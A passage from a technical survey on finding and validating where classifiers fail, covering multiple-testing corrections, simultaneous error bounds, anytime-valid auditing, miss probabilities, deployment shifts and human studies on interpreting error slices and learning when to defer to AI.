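The Bonferroni correction limits the probability of making even one false report. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the false discovery rate, the average share of reports that are false. It uses each region's p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as bad as the one observed if the classifier does no worse there. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with q/L, the second with 2q/L and so on, where L is the number of tests and q is the permitted false discovery rate.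 It reports every region up to the last one that passes. With five p-values of 0.001, 0.015, 0.028, 0.039 and 0.2 and q = 0.05, it reports four regions, while Bonferroni would report only one.

*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) is a toolbox for medical images that uses Holm–Bonferroni, a slightly less strict version of Bonferroni. Sutariya and Petersen warn against choosing which subgroups to test after looking at the results, because a correction can't account for comparisons the investigator made by eye. Their toolbox instead tests every combination of up to a chosen number of attributes, if the group is large enough.

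A gap that passes such a test still needs interpretation. Sutariya and Petersen found that a skin cancer classifier's accuracy differed significantly between subgroups, but its AUC did not. They attribute the accuracy gaps mainly to differences in the subgroups' share of malignant lesions. These subgroups could still be failure regions, since the definition uses accuracy, but the results don't suggest that the classifier is worse at telling malignant from benign lesions in them.

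### SliceFinder and SubROC

Chung and colleagues point out that even eight tests at the 5% level give a 34% chance of at least one false report. Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg both require the number of tests in advance, which isn't known for SliceFinder because its search stops once it has found enough slices. SliceFinder instead uses Foster and Stine's alpha-investing procedure. The search starts with a budget, such as 0.05, and stakes some of it on each test. A significant result adds to the budget, and any other result loses the stake. SliceFinder stakes the whole budget each time because it tests large slices first, and Chung and colleagues expect these to include most of the real failures.

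Chung and colleagues state the guarantee as a limit on the ratio of the expected number of false reports to the expected number of reports. As written, it can't hold for a classifier with no failure regions, because every report is then false and the ratio is 1. Foster and Stine's version avoids this problem by adding a constant to the denominator.

A more practical weakness is that SliceFinder discards slices with a small effect size before testing the rest for significance on the same data. In the example with 1,000 groups, an effect-size threshold of 0.25 would leave only the four or so groups with at least 12 errors. SliceFinder would then run about four tests instead of 1,000, and it would probably report all of these groups because each p-value would be below 0.02. Alpha-investing corrects for the tests SliceFinder runs, but not for the slices it has already discarded. Users should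 therefore confirm its slices on held-out data.

*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun et al., 2025) searches one part of the data for groups on which the classifier has an unusually low AUC, or does unusually badly on a similar performance measure, then tests these groups on another part. For each group, it draws 1,000 random subsets of the second part with the same size and class balance as the group. The p-value is the share of those subsets that score at least as badly as the group. It then applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, a stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg that remains valid however the groups overlap.

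On the five data sets in the researchers' main comparison, a plain search using the AUC or a related score returned 50 top groups, and only five passed the test. On one large set of census data, the top five groups by AUC had 25 members on average, and their AUC was 0.95 below the overall figure. When the researchers made the search favour larger and more balanced groups, the top five had 6,753 members on average and all passed. Their AUC was only 0.05 below the overall figure, so these failures are probably real but may be too small to matter.

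If none of the 1,000 random subsets scores as badly as the group, the test gives a p-value of zero, which passes any correction for testing many groups. A group with a true p-value of 0.0005 would get a zero about 61% of the time, even though a list of 100 groups may require a p-value below 0.0001. An easy and standard fix is to add one to both the number of subsets that score as badly and the total number of subsets, which makes the smallest possible p-value 1/1,001. Reporting even one group from such a list would then require at least 10,000 random subsets.

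### Bounds that hold for every group at once

Another approach is to calculate a margin of error wide enough to cover every group in a collection. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, do this with the bootstrap, which imitates the collection of new data by drawing repeatedly from the existing data:

1. Draw as many examples as the audit data contain, putting each one back after drawing it.
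2. Calculate how far each group's error rate in this new sample is from its rate in the original data, scaled to allow for the group's size.
3. Record the largest of these differences.
4. Repeat this several hundred times, and use the value that 95% of the recorded differences stay below to set the margins.

The margins are wider for smaller groups. With 95% probability, all the bounds are correct at the same time, so an investigator can pick the worst group after seeing the results and still trust its bound, without separate data for the search. However, the rules that define the collection of groups must not be too flexible. The collection can consist of age ranges, for example, but not of every possible set of images.

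Cherian and Candès tried this on a model that returns a range meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. They used 4,000 data points to check 1,275 intervals of the input variable. They found with 95% confidence that the model's ranges contained the right answer at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1. A bound like this is useful even when the audit finds no failures, because it shows how bad an undetected failure could be at most.

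The guarantee is exact only in the limit of large samples. In one simulation with a target of 90%, all the bounds were correct 81% of the time with 200 data points and 88% of the time with 1,600. The bounds can also be too wide to help. In the same simulation, Cherian and Candès tried to certify the intervals where the model's error was below a limit. They could certify only 15% of these intervals with 100 data points and 74% with 1,600.

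When reporting failures, they consider it enough to limit the false discovery rate, since wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly declaring it safe. To do this, they apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to bootstrap p-values. They tested the method on COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and looked for groups in which it wrongly rated people as high-risk at least five percentage points more often than average. Earlier work had concentrated on race, but they flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, and among African-American defendants they traced the problem to the younger ones.

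### Comparison with decoys

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, estimate the effect of chance with artificial groups. Their procedure, JANUS, starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as "the question is long". For each property, it calculates the difference in error rate between examples with and without it. It then creates decoys by shuffling a property's yes-or-no values among the examples, so any difference for a decoy comes from chance. The estimated share of false findings above a threshold is:

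(L/K) × D / R

Here L is the number of real properties and K is the number of decoys. R is the number of real properties whose difference reaches the threshold, and D is the same count for decoys. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. It reports a property only if the difference on held-out data has the same direction and is at least ten points.

Repantis and colleagues tested JANUS on the answers of the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, but the procedure would work equally well on a classifier's errors. They built a task in which the model had to find a code in a set of tables. Its error rate was 65% when the last part of the search took three lookups and 7.5% when it took one. JANUS confirmed this difference and five others, four of which were variants of the same pattern.

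On two public benchmarks it confirmed nothing, while SliceLine returned groups with error rates as high as 93% on one of them, against 51% overall. Such large differences can shrink on new data. In a separate analysis of that benchmark, twenty properties had a difference of at least ten points in the search data, but only one exceeded the decoy threshold, and its difference fell from 36 points to 5 on the held-out data.

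Repantis and colleagues acknowledge that the decoys don't provide a formal guarantee. They shuffled the errors so that every finding would be false, and counted how often each procedure still selected any property. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, JANUS selected at least one 23.0% of the time before the held-out check and 8.5% after it. With Benjamini–Hochberg in place of the decoys, the rates were 4.6% and 1.4%.

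Most of this follows from the formula. If no decoy reaches the threshold, the estimate is zero, so the strongest property passes whenever its difference is larger than those of all 100 decoys. If the properties were independent, the largest of the 141 differences would belong to a real property 29% of the time (41 of 141). Using 1,000 decoys reduced the two rates to 9.8% and 3.7%. With the same 10% limit, Benjamini–Hochberg confirmed the same six differences in the built task and made fewer false reports. There is therefore little reason to prefer decoys when an ordinary p-value is available.

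### Testing while choosing the next input

Someone using a tool like AdaVision chooses each new image based on earlier results and stops when satisfied. Ordinary significance tests aren't valid for data collected this way. If the user recalculates a p-value after every image and stops as soon as it falls below 5%, they will eventually report a failure even if there is none.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) replaces the p-value with a series of bets. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money. At each step, the auditor chooses a group that makes up at least a stated share of all inputs (5% in the experiments), draws an input from it at random, and bets that the classifier will get it wrong.

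Suppose the classifier should be at least 85% accurate in every such group, but the auditor suspects an accuracy of 60%. An error multiplies the auditor's money by 0.40/0.15, or 2.67, and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or 0.71. If the true accuracy is 85%, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 2.67 + 0.85 × 0.71 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain, and the probability that the money ever grows from 1 unit to 20 is at most 1 in 20. Five errors in ten inputs bring it to 23.6 units, so the auditor can report a failure at the 5% level. "Anytime-valid" means that this guarantee holds whenever the auditor stops. It also holds however they chose the groups.

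But the inputs must be random draws from the chosen groups. AdaVision retrieves the images closest to earlier failures, so it would need a further random sample.

The hypothesis that the auditor bets against also lacks a coherence condition, since it covers every sufficiently large group, whether or not anyone could describe it. The pedestrian classifier's 500 errors make up 5% of its data, so they count as a group with 0% accuracy, and the hypothesis is false before the audit begins. Winning the bets shows that the auditor can predict where errors are common, but someone still has to describe the region.

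Zhou and colleagues tested their method on a program that extracts 28 categories of information from clinical notes, with accuracy ranging from 58% to 100% across categories. Their automatic auditor wasn't given these accuracies but learned to sample the worst categories most often. They also tested the method on a classifier of bird photographs, but they simulated which predictions were correct, so this test shows little about how natural failures are distributed.

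### The chance of missing a region

If someone draws n inputs at random and a region makes up a share p of all inputs, the chance that the sample contains at least one input from the region is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a region with a share of 0.1% and a sample of 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. But the classifier may get that input right. If its error rate in the region is e, each draw has a probability of pe of producing an error from the region, and the chance of seeing at least one is:

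1 − (1 − pe)ⁿ

If a region contains 0.1% of inputs and the classifier gets 30% of them wrong, a random sample of 1,000 inputs has a 74% chance (0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰) of including none of those errors. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 10,000 inputs.

But one error is rarely enough to reveal a region, especially among hundreds of unrelated errors. If an investigator needs to see three similar errors before noticing a pattern, testing 10,000 inputs gives only a 58% chance of seeing three, and a 95% chance requires about 21,000 inputs.

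These formulas assume random, independent draws, so they don't apply to prototypes, criticisms or other chosen inputs. MMD-critic always chooses the same points from the same data with the same settings, so a region's share of the data is not its probability of being included. A rare but unusual region may be certain to receive a criticism, and a region that looks ordinary in the embedding may never receive one. Picking inputs that resemble earlier failures can make a region much easier to find than the formulas suggest, or lead a person away from it. The only way to estimate how likely these methods are to miss a region is to test them on known regions.

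Stratified sampling is an exception. If an investigator randomly draws 100 images of each kind of weather, the formula works within each kind, where p is the fraction of images with that weather that fall in the region.

### What an audit that finds nothing can rule out

An empty result from a described region is easy to interpret. If an investigator tests a detector on 100 random photographs of snow-covered signs and finds no errors, its error rate on such photographs could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). With only ten photographs, it could be as high as 26%.

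An empty result from a search over many groups is weaker evidence, because a group has to pass several filters. Repantis and colleagues simulated JANUS with the sample sizes of their three audits. It confirmed a property that truly raised the error rate by 15 points only 3.8% to 9.7% of the time. Even if such a property had been on the list for the public benchmarks, JANUS would most likely have missed it. For JANUS to confirm a property about 80% of the time, the property had to raise the error rate by at least 36 points, and by at least 46 points in one audit.

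They also give an approximate formula for the number of held-out examples an audit needs. Suppose the error rate is 40% without the property and 55% with it, and half of the examples have the property. An audit would then need about 280 held-out examples for an 80% chance that the property passes the ten-point held-out check. Their audits used 60 to 80. If only 2% of the examples have the property, an audit would need about 3,600.

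A search of a smaller sample can also miss a region. Chung and colleagues ran SliceFinder on 1/128 of their census data, or about 230 rows, and report that it still had an accuracy of 0.88 relative to a full search. But their measure counts the rows that the slices cover, so it depends mostly on large slices such as married people. The two small slices defined by capital gains had 94 and 67 rows in the full data. A sample of this size would contain no rows from the first slice 48% of the time, and none from the second 59% of the time.

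Even with enough data, a search can miss a failure because of the score it uses. Siegl and colleagues reversed a classifier's predictions for 54 people in a census data set, which lowered the AUC in that group from 0.90 to 0.10. Their search found the group when it used the AUC, but not when it used either of two other scores.

Zhou and colleagues have a test for deciding when a classifier passes an audit. After a set number of inputs, the auditor also starts betting that the classifier does well in the groups the audit selects. If those bets succeed, the classifier passes. In simulations, auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a failure. These passes correctly indicated that the auditor would not find the failure, but a reader could easily take them as proof that no failure existed. Zhou and colleagues proved that the two conclusions coincide in the long run only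 if the auditor's strategy is sure to find any failure that exists.

If a test set comes from a city without snow, p is zero for snow-covered signs, so no value of n is large enough to reveal a failure on them. Cherian and Candès's bounds can't help, because they cover only groups with examples in the data. Generated images can fill the gap, but Zhou and colleagues caution that the result then applies to the generator's distribution of images. A failure found this way may be rarer in reality than the audit's minimum share, and a classifier may pass because the generator doesn't produce the images it would fail on.

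### Changes after deployment

A failure map describes a classifier on a particular mix of inputs, which can change. Suppose night scenes rise from 2% to 30% of the pedestrian classifier's inputs in winter. If the error rates stay at 30% at night and 4.5% otherwise, the overall error rate rises from 5% to about 12%. Someone who monitors only the overall rate might conclude that the classifier has deteriorated. The gap between the night error rate and the overall rate falls from 25 points to 18, so night scenes no longer meet a 20-point threshold, even though their error rate hasn't changed.

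An investigator can predict changes like this by multiplying each region's error rate by its new share of the inputs. This requires a way to recognise the region but no new labels. Cherian and Candès extend their bounds to such changes by giving some audited examples more weight than others. But reweighting can't represent new kinds of input, and it gives the wrong answer if the inputs within a region change too, for example because the cars get new cameras. The investigator needs new labelled data in those cases and after any update to the classifier.

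Correct labels are often scarce once a classifier is in use, but people may report its mistakes. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users. Dividing the first share by the second gives the same ratio, s/d, that relates a share of errors to an error rate, with reports in place of errors. The paper's tests allow repeated checks as reports arrive and correct for the number of groups.

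A high ratio can also mean that a group is more likely to report problems. Dai and colleagues therefore divide it by the largest difference in reporting that seems plausible. Suppose a group's share of the reports is 1.75 times its share of users, and it files at most 1.25 times as many reports per harmful event as the average. Its rate of harm is then at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The reports can't show whether 1.25 is the right limit.

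On records of vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, the method identified groups that researchers already knew were at higher risk, using a fraction of the data behind the original discoveries. It may work less well for classifiers whose mistakes go unnoticed. If a classifier misses a collapsed lung, the patient may never learn of the error, so people could report the most dangerous failures least often.

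## What people conclude from the examples

A group of misclassified images is only useful if the person looking at it draws the right conclusion about other images. Someone who wrongly concludes that a detector fails in snow may send a team to photograph snowy roads, and training on those photographs could make the detector worse elsewhere. Benchmarks with planted failures can't reveal such mistakes, because nobody has to interpret the groups. The pilot study of MMD-critic involved people, but they sorted animals and never saw a classifier's predictions.

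### From twenty images to a hypothesis

Johnson and colleagues tested whether people who look at slices form correct failure hypotheses. They trained an image classifier on COCO and planted no failures in it. For each of five objects (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took the top four slices from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot, and four random samples of misclassified images as a baseline. That made 60 slices. Every image contained the object, so every error was a failure to detect it.

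The 15 participants were computer science students with some training or experience in machine learning. Each studied 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they saw the top 20 images, with the misses outlined in red, and described one group of images on which they thought the classifier did worse. They also marked which of the 20 images fitted their description. This gave 180 hypotheses, three for each slice.

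To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank images of the object by similarity to the description, looked at the top 80, and kept up to 40 that matched. They chose these images without seeing the classifier's results on them. They then compared its accuracy on the matching images with its accuracy on the 100 images closest to the object's name alone. A hypothesis counted as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. The researchers left out 44 hypotheses for which they found fewer than 15 matching images.

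| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Domino helped, but more than a quarter of the hypotheses based on its slices were still wrong. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot had found more of the planted failures in COCO than Domino did, so people may not learn more from the slices of a method that does better on a benchmark.

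The evidence is weaker than 136 checked hypotheses would suggest. Each person contributed up to 12 of them and each slice up to three, but the statistical test treated them all as independent. Johnson and colleagues call the matching images new but describe drawing them from the same test images that the methods had searched, so some may have been in the slice itself. That would make a hypothesis look better than it would on held-out data. The study also had no comparison group that wrote hypotheses without seeing any errors. A person might guess that a detector misses partly hidden objects, and some of the 35% may come from such guesses.

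The percentages also depend on how the researchers searched for matching images. They repeated the check in two other ways:

| How they measured the gap | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching images against images retrieved by the object's name | 73% | 49% | 35% | 51% |
| Matching images against all images of the object | 53% | 41% | 20% | 37% |
| Contrastive search against all images of the object | 89% | 67% | 48% | 68% |

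The classifier found broccoli in 58% of all broccoli images, but in 88% of the 100 images that CLIP ranked closest to "a photo of broccoli". Those 100 images tend to be clear views. Images that CLIP retrieves for a hypothesis are probably easier than average too, so comparing them with all images of the object hides some real failures.

The contrastive search ranks images by how much better they fit the hypothesis than they fit the object's name. An ordinary search for a giraffe with a zebra may instead return images that look especially like giraffes but contain no zebra. In a trial with five hypotheses, 75% of the images from the contrastive search matched, compared with 48% from the ordinary one. But among the matching images, the classifier was less accurate on those from the contrastive search (30%) than on those from the ordinary one (47%), so the contrastive search may exaggerate failures.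 Domino came first and random errors last under all three measures, so the order is more trustworthy than any of the percentages.

### Coherence does not imply correctness

Among the hypotheses based on Domino and PlaneSpot, the number of images that fitted had almost no correlation with whether the hypothesis was correct, even though a slice seems most convincing when nearly all its images fit one description. The correlation was 0.06, where 1 would be a perfect match. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall. With only about 85 hypotheses, the study could have missed a weak correlation, but probably not one above 0.3.

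The base-rate fallacy can explain this. A method that looks for concentrated errors could return a slice of 20 daylight streets that the pedestrian classifier misclassified. A reader would naturally conclude that the classifier fails on daylight streets, although its error rate on them is only average.

Researchers who score slices only by coherence therefore can't tell whether the slices will mislead people. Domino and PlaneSpot were equally good when judged by how many images fitted a description, but people were right 73% of the time with one and 49% with the other. Definitions can have the same problem. Yu and colleagues require the average loss in a slice to exceed the overall average by a set margin, and the slice to be as coherent as possible. The 20 misclassified daylight streets would meet both requirements, but they are not a failure region, because a failure region includes every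 image that fits its description.

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) takes up this criticism and treats slice discovery only as a source of hypotheses. Its tool, SemSlicer, starts from a description and tries to find all the examples that fit it, so a developer can measure the error rate on the whole group.

Coherence still matters. Participants found the random errors harder to describe than the slices from either method, and fewer of their hypotheses about the random errors were correct. But once a slice is coherent enough for people to describe, making it more coherent seems to do little to make the description correct.

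### When readers disagree

All three readers gave the same description for only 10 of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. For one of these, they wrote that the classifier did worse on broccoli on pizza. Two of the three agreed on another 18 slices, and all three differed on the remaining 12. These counts are generous, because the researchers accepted a match if either of two annotators judged that the descriptions meant the same thing. The annotators disagreed on 22 of the 48 matches.

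Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions, which asked for a single group. In an early pilot without this rule, people often named two, such as giraffes in silhouette or giraffes next to a striped animal. Slice discovery methods often merge separate failures, so two people could each correctly describe a different failure in the same slice. A developer who asks only one person to read the slices may therefore miss a failure the method found. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could discuss several candidate hypotheses for each slice. Testing all of them, with a correction for the number of tests, would be better still.

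Readers who agree on a description may still disagree about which examples it covers. Johnson and colleagues give the example of stop signs "far away from the camera", which doesn't specify how far. They wrote a labelling guide for the hypotheses in their study and checked it against the images each participant had marked. For people feeding a giraffe, for instance, they required a person in the picture and food in either the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth.

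### Choosing examples to teach from

Doctors or drivers who use a classifier, unlike the developers who test it, have to decide one input at a time whether to rely on its output. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) uses a mathematical model of how people generalise to choose examples for teaching them when to rely on the classifier.

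In this model, the learner starts with a habit, such as relying on the AI whenever a question looks hard. Each teaching example adds a lesson, either "rely on the AI" or "answer yourself", and a radius that determines how similar a new case must be for the lesson to apply. If a new case falls within the radius of several examples, the learner takes a vote among their lessons, giving more weight to more similar examples. If it falls within none, the learner follows the original habit. Mozannar and colleagues based the model on research suggesting that people make decisions by recalling similar experiences.

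The teaching method uses the expected errors of the AI and the person to determine which action is better for each case in a labelled collection. It then searches greedily, adding at each step the example and radius that would most reduce the errors of the person and the AI together.

The best teaching examples depend on the learner's habits as well as on where the AI fails. Suppose someone lets the AI answer every question, but would get 60% right without it. Of 100 questions, the AI gets the 50 about politics right and the 30 about films and 20 about plants wrong, a total of 50 errors. Teaching the person to answer film questions without the AI would cut the film errors from 30 to 12, removing 18, and doing the same for plants would remove 12. The method therefore teaches films first and plants second, and leaves out politics because the person already relies on the AI there. For someone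 who never used the AI, it would teach only politics.

If all the cases within each radius have the same best action, the greedy search comes with a guarantee:

errors after teaching ≤ (1 − 1/e) × errors with the best possible set + (1/e) × errors without teaching

In the example, 50 errors remain with no teaching and 20 remain with the best set of two lessons, so the guarantee is that at most 31 errors will remain. It also holds only if the learner applies each lesson to exactly the intended cases, which a real person may not do.

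Simulated learners who follow the model do very well. On CIFAR-10 photographs, four teaching examples raised the accuracy of a simulated person working with a classifier from 91.0% to 96.3%. Perfect decisions about when to rely on the classifier would have given 97.9%. In another simulation, the teacher knew neither the learner's habit nor where the learner made mistakes, and the learner misjudged the radius. After thirty examples, accuracy was still 15.1 points below the best possible, hardly better than the 16.7-point gap without teaching. The study with real people may have the same problem, because the researchers also chose the examples without knowing the participants' habits or where they made mistakes.

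### What the learners took away

For that study, Mozannar and colleagues used questions about pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia. They first examined a leading question-answering model, but found only a few small regions of error, and one cluster with unusually low scores had no apparent theme. They therefore simulated an AI that was always right or always wrong on each of 11 topics, such as plants, politics and football. This let them tell whether a learner had drawn the right lesson, but the simulated failures were much tidier than natural ones.

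Fifty online workers went through nine teaching examples. Each example had four steps:

1. The learner answered a question or left it to the AI.
2. The learner saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and which action would have been better.
3. The learner saw two related questions, one just inside the example's radius and one just outside it, for which the opposite action was best. Ten characteristic words described the region.
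4. The learner wrote down a lesson, which stayed on the screen during the later test.

A second group of 50 learned from examples chosen with LIME, a method that scores words by their influence on a prediction. They also answered nine questions, got feedback and wrote lessons, but didn't see the two related questions or the ten words. A third group of 50 had no teaching. Unlike the taught groups, they could see the AI's answer in the test before deciding whether to use it.

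The test had 15 questions, and the AI was wrong on eight. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how closely an answer's wording matches that of the correct answer.

| | Mozannar and colleagues' teaching | Teaching with LIME | No teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners with correct lessons | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | – |
| Overall score | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Score on questions they answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
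| Score on questions they left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |

Significantly more people drew the right conclusions with the new method than with LIME. But the two courses differed in the related questions, the list of words and how the researchers chose the examples, so the result doesn't show which of these helped.

The taught group did not score higher overall than the untaught group. But untaught people could still reject AI answers that looked wrong, which made any benefit from teaching harder to detect. The study can't separate the effect of teaching from the effect of seeing the AI's answers, because it had no group that got neither.

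The last row of the table is the most discouraging. The AI was right on seven of the 15 questions, so someone who left questions to it at random would score about 47 on them. The taught group scored 50.7. Even the 25 people with correct lessons evidently still relied on the AI where they knew it failed. They scored only 53.4, with a margin of error of 6.7, although their lessons were on the screen. If they had followed those lessons consistently, they would have scored close to 100 on the topics they had learned about, because the AI was either always right or always wrong on each topic.

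People with correct lessons scored higher overall, at 62.8 compared with 53.5 for the rest of their group. The lessons may have helped, but careful readers would probably both write better lessons and answer more questions correctly.

### Teaching with a real detector

If half the learners write the wrong lesson, one remedy is to write it for them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to do this. The model first describes a region from captions of 15 examples inside it and five outside. An embedding search then finds an outside example that fits the description well and an inside example that fits it badly. The model uses both to revise its description, and the process repeats.

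For one region, the first description was of a highway at night in varied weather. The search found a city street at night with many cars. After two revisions, the description said that the highway was uncongested. The captions of the original images had never mentioned this because they listed only what was present.

The researchers tested this method on groups of COCO images that each contained a particular object. The language model described the apple images as "fruit" without outside examples and as "apple" with them. The average improvement was small, though. On one measure of similarity to the correct word, the score was 65.1 without outside examples, 67.0 with them, and 66.0 after five rounds of revision. Each figure has a standard error of about 3, so this is weak evidence that the outside examples helped.

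The team then taught online workers about a real detector that looked for traffic lights in blurred street photographs. They chose regions where people tended to rely on the detector too much or too little, so it didn't necessarily do badly in them. Each condition had 50 participants.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Detector alone | 79.0% |
| Person alone | 78.5% |
| Person with detector, no teaching | 77.2% |
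| Teaching with the new regions and descriptions | 82.6% |
| Teaching with Domino's regions, no descriptions | 80.4% |
| Teaching with the new regions, plus advice on each image | 79.9% |

The new teaching improved accuracy significantly, by 5.4 points over no teaching. Teaching with Domino's regions did not improve it significantly. But the two kinds of teaching differed by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the results don't show that the new regions were better than Domino's. The Domino group saw no descriptions, so even a clear difference could have come from the descriptions rather than the regions.

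All participants had read a short summary of the detector's accuracy, which gave figures such as 90% on images with more than five traffic lights and 62% on those with one to four. The untaught group still did no better than the detector alone, so error rates alone may not be enough to change how people use a classifier.

The same kind of teaching had no effect when people answered multiple-choice questions with the help of GPT-3.5, a language model. Their accuracy was 75.0% without teaching and 74.4% with it. Many of GPT-3.5's explanations for its answers expressed uncertainty, so people may already have known when to be careful.

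### Examples for judging one prediction

Examples can also help someone judge a single prediction without learning anything general about the classifier. These are usually the nearest neighbours, the training examples most similar to the input. But if a classifier mistakes an oddly written 4 for a 5, the nearest examples among the 5s are likely to be odd too, and they make the mistake look reasonable.

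Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, show typical members of the predicted class instead. They build an average image of each class by taking the median of every pixel. They then use attribution methods, including LIME, to find the parts of the image that matter most for the class, and choose the three training images closest to the average image in those parts.

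The formula for this last step doesn't include the image under test. If the method ranks every training image in the class this way, as Ford and Keane describe, all inputs with the same predicted class get the same three examples, which effectively serve as prototypes of the class.

Ford and Keane tested the method on 98 native English speakers, using handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Each person judged 36 predictions, half of them wrong, with the help of three examples per prediction.

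| | Nearest neighbours | Feature-guided examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 65% | 70% |
| Wrong judgements | 21% | 17% |
| Rating of wrong predictions (5 = certainly correct) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of correct predictions | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Seconds per prediction | 15.7 | 12.9 |

The typical examples helped people spot errors without making them doubt correct predictions. They did not change how much people trusted the system, and people did not find them more helpful. The improvement is modest, and the study had no group without examples, so we can't tell how much either kind helped. People judged each prediction separately, so the study also provides no evidence about failure hypotheses. The method needs attributions, and the system it builds on uses the classifier's internal activations, so black-box access is not enough.

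### Conclusions that are too broad or too narrow

In Mozannar and colleagues' 2021 study, 14 of the 25 people who drew wrong lessons had noticed something relevant but generalized it to the wrong set of questions, or had focused on the form of the question. One wrote that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was good at questions about musicians. Someone who believed this would also trust the AI on questions about film actors, which it always got wrong. Another wrote that it "isn't good at comparing media release dates", when it failed on all questions about films. That lesson is true but too narrow, since someone who believed it would have no reason to distrust the AI on a question about a film's director.

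A single example can't show how far to generalise. A misclassified photograph of a bus at night in the rain could equally mean that the classifier fails on buses, on night scenes, on rain, or on any combination of these. People generalise using their own sense of which inputs are alike. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) reports surveys in which people saw whether a language model had answered one question correctly and then revised their expectations for another. One participant explained that the model "had a problem with an easy question", and another that a question was "just math, it should know". This reasoning is sensible for predicting a person's performance, but a classifier can fail on images that people find easy and succeed on ones they find hard, so the same reasoning can mislead people about which inputs it fails on.

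Showing where a region ends is a natural remedy, and both teaching methods try it. One adds related questions just outside the radius, and the other gives the language model examples from outside the region. Neither study isolated a clear benefit. Outside examples also correct only the description of a group, so the resulting hypothesis still needs to be tested.

### Confirmation bias and counter-examples

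Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief instead of evidence that could refute it. Psychologists study it with a game in which the player tries to discover a hidden rule about three numbers by proposing triples and learning whether they fit. Suppose the rule is "any increasing numbers" and the player suspects "even numbers going up by two". If the player proposes only triples like 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24, they will all fit, and the player will never learn that the guess is too narrow. Proposing 1, 2, 7 would reveal the mistake, because it fits the rule but not the guess.

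Language models make the same mistake. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) reports that eleven models played this game and often proposed triples that fitted their own guess, which made them slower and less likely to find the rule. Instructions designed to help people avoid this mistake raised the models' average success rate from 42% to 56%. Tools that use a language model to turn a classifier's errors into hypotheses may have the same problem, and the instructions would be easy to add to them. However, the experiment used number rules, not a classifier's errors.

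Tools for studying errors can encourage the bias. Johnson and colleagues point out that most of these tools help users find more examples like those that already support their hypothesis. They suggest retrieving examples that contradict it instead, but they did not test this. Some of their participants had asked for something similar, and one wanted to see other images from the data set to find out "how good my label (hypothesis) was".

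Retrieving only counter-evidence would create the opposite problem. In the number game, one counter-example refutes a rule, but a failure hypothesis is about an error rate. The pedestrian classifier gets 140 of its 200 night scenes right, so a tool that searched for contradictions could fill the screen with correctly classified images and lead the user to drop a true hypothesis. A random sample of the images that fit the description avoids both problems, and it can be small. Suppose the user looks at ten images and drops the hypothesis if the classifier got at most one wrong. The user would then drop the false hypothesis about daylight streets 91% of the time and the true one about night scenes only 15% of the time. The hypothesis would still need a proper test on held-out data.

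Several tools already let users check a hypothesis as they form it. Zhang and colleagues built an interface for GH-ESD in which users submit a hypothesis and see how accuracy or the error rate changes with how well the objects fit it. An earlier tool, Deblinder, starts from written reports of a classifier's mistakes. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to explain why an eyeglasses detector had failed on particular photographs, and collected 163 reports. Like any list of errors, the reports can't be used on their own to calculate an error rate. The workers' explanations could also be wrong. A worker might blame clear frames, for example, when the detector actually failed because the people in those photographs wore their glasses low on the nose.

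Deblinder therefore lets users test a hypothesis by searching the web for new photographs that fit it and recording how often the detector is right, or by editing a photograph, for example by darkening the frames, to see whether the output changes. Cabrera and colleagues report that ten practitioners who tried the tool for up to an hour found consistent failures with supporting evidence. But all ten had access to these checks, so the study can't show how many false hypotheses the checks prevented.

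## Locating a failure and explaining it

A worker who blames clear frames for an eyeglasses detector's mistakes makes two claims at once. One is that the detector does worse on clear frames, and the other is that the frames are the reason. Either can be true without the other, and they need different evidence. Claims about a classifier's mistakes fall into three kinds:

- **Location** is about where the classifier fails. The answer is a failure region with an error rate, and new labelled inputs from the region can refute it.
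- **Feature attribution** is about which parts of one input moved the output. The answer is a score for each part, and changing a part and reading the new output can refute it.
- **Mechanistic explanation** is about which internal computation produced the output. The answer names components of the network and what they do, and changing their activations can refute it.

### Three answers for one X-ray

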